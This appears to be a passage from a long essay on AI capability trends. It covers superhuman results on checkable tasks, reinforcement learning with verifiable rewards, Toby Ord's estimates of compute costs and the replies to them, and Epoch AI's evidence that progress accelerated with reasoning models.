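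The sixteenfold rise took only 13 months, but the best model still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. The same models were ahead of every expert in mathematics but behind ordinary freelancers on these projects, even though those freelancers rarely solve open mathematical problems. Steinhardt had expected this kind of uneven profile and warned against thinking of GPT2030 as a "sped-up human".

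### Superhuman where someone could write the test

Models most clearly surpassed people on tasks where success could be defined in advance. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and an attack on a program works or fails. Forecasts also have clear scoring rules, but the outcomes may take months to arrive. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

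This pattern counts against the claim that the next models would be superhuman in ways we cannot specify. Steinhardt specified several of the ways three years in advance, and they were among the easiest abilities to test.

A prediction that models will be superhuman at mathematics by unknown means is much more specific than the original claim that they will be superhuman in ways we cannot specify. A defender of that claim can reply that although anyone could ask whether the Navier–Stokes equations blow up, nobody could describe the proof beforehand or list the 32 problems that would be solved. The same was true of chess programs in the 1990s. Nobody could list the moves they would play, but everyone knew they were good at chess.

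This pattern is limited evidence of what models can do elsewhere, because superhuman ability is easiest to notice where results are easy to check. If a model had better literary taste than any critic, critics would still have to judge it, and they might mark it down for disagreeing with them.

Recognizing anonymous authors is also an exception. The ability is easy to check, but few people had thought to test for it. It fits the original claim better than the mathematics does, and it shows that a task can be checkable even if nobody trained models to do it.

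### How a model learns from a checker

Much of the advantage on checkable tasks comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program takes over from the people who rate answers in RLHF. Training repeats these steps:

1. The developer picks a problem that a program can mark, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a coding task with tests.
2. The model makes several attempts, writing out its reasoning each time.
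3. The program gives each attempt a score, for example 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

In a simplified version of GRPO, a common method of this kind, the strength of the adjustment is:

adjustment = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The model becomes more likely to repeat what the successful attempts did, such as checking a result by a second method. If all eight fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, which is one reason to start from a capable pretrained model.

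In pretraining, a model does well by predicting what people wrote. Here the score depends only on whether the answer is right, so an unfamiliar argument earns as much as a textbook one. The drawback is that feedback is scarce. An attempt of 10,000 tokens may produce a single score, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token.

The same training makes longer reasoning worthwhile. A model can work through a problem in writing, notice an error and start again. If attempts that do this succeed more often, the training reinforces them, and the model learns to use much more inference compute. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord argues that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, and a smaller part came from better reasoning at the same length.

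### Ord's ten thousand to one

To estimate the returns on additional compute, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with roughly 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with a similar increase in reinforcement learning compute.

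The second line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. A rise from 20% to 80% needs 100 times more compute for inference or about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. Ord found some support in a chart for the later model o3, where a 10,000-fold increase took scores from about 26% to 88%.

He also estimated how much reinforcement learning would have to grow to produce a gain the size of one "GPT". Outside estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three orders of magnitude. He doubled that to six, so reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold.

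Such increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning had been a tiny part of the cost. The table shows three tenfold increases, with the cost of pretraining set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the total cost, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought leading companies were close to spending equal amounts on the two kinds of training. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

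### The replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, but it questions the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's comparison. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes were estimated from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, the same as for inference.

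Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. That is about nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI adds that the trend may make small models look better than they are, since they often do better on benchmarks than in real use.

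Another objection is that using more compute for a larger task should not count as inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks cost more whether a person or a model does them. Suppose that a model does a one-hour job for $3 where a person charges $100, and its successor does a ten-hour job for $30 where a person charges $1,000. The model's cost has grown tenfold but is still 3% of the human price, so the improvement has not made AI less competitive. According to the post, most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, though the exceptions probably include some of the advances behind the gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad.

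A commenter on the post now titled *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes a test that anyone with the data can run, which is to compare growth rates. If the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete, the cost per hour of human work replaced is rising.

Ord's figure is best treated as a rough estimate for OpenAI's methods of 2024 and 2025. His point about cost doesn't depend on the exact number, because any kind of training becomes expensive once it dominates the budget. Better algorithms can delay that problem, but they are a further advance in method that nobody can count on arriving on schedule.

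### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether reasoning models had changed the pace of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, to four measures of ability. It then checked how well each curve predicted later models' scores when fitted only to earlier data.

Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the trend best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

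Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. A program can mark these tasks too, so automatic marking alone was not enough to speed up progress. However, there was little data from before reasoning models, and a small change could have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be mostly confined to programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy.

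By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores on its main index rose by 14 points per year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best earlier models. The table gives some current scores, which change slightly whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index.

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
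| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The index rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and another 24 in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. The trend for reasoning models had implied a score of 168 by mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

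In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nost looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some people attributed the second speedup to AI agents helping to develop new models. nost suggested that it could instead be the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic later. If so, each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole was not accelerating repeatedly. The data for individual companies are sparse, and coding agents could also have helped.

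### Another kind of scaling, or a rescue?

One reading of this history is that scaling never stopped and only moved to a different part of the process. Scores on the o1 charts rise in fairly straight lines with each tenfold increase in compute, much like earlier scaling trends. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning grew about a millionfold by October 2025. The Navier–Stokes proof used a very large amount of inference compute, with 10,000 agents running for days. Pretraining also remained necessary. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

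On the second reading, progress was slowing until a new training method sped it up. GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had released, yet it scored only 12 points above GPT-4 after two years. At that rate, about 6 points per year, the best models would have reached roughly 146 by November 2026, which is about what o3 scored in April 2025. They actually scored 28 points higher, and that extra gain came after developers began training models differently.

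The second reading better explains why progress sped up in 2024. More compute had been available all along, but developers could not use it for long reasoning until they had a method that made such reasoning lead to correct answers. The first reading better describes what happened next, when companies put large amounts of compute into the new method and scores kept rising.

The cause of the speedup matters more for the argument from GPT-2 to GPT-4. According to that argument, another hundredfold increase in training compute would bring large gains. The gains came, but mostly from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which had played no part in the earlier jumps. Aschenbrenner was closer to right than people who extrapolated compute alone, because he had said in 2024 that language models needed their own version of AlphaGo's second stage, which this training closely resembles.

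The boost from reinforcement learning might not last. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale, and that the old trend would resume once it had caught up, less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Ord's cost argument also suggests the boost would fade. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in the index by November 2026, but this doesn't show that easy gains from reinforcement learning remained. OpenAI's pretraining had started improving quickly again that year, which could have offset shrinking gains from reinforcement learning.

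The published loss curves cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Companies can also substitute one for the other to some extent. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. A cleaner test, which only the companies have the models to run, would give the same reinforcement learning to a pretrained model from 2023 and one from 2026, then let both reason for the same length of time. The difference in their performance would show what better pretraining had contributed.
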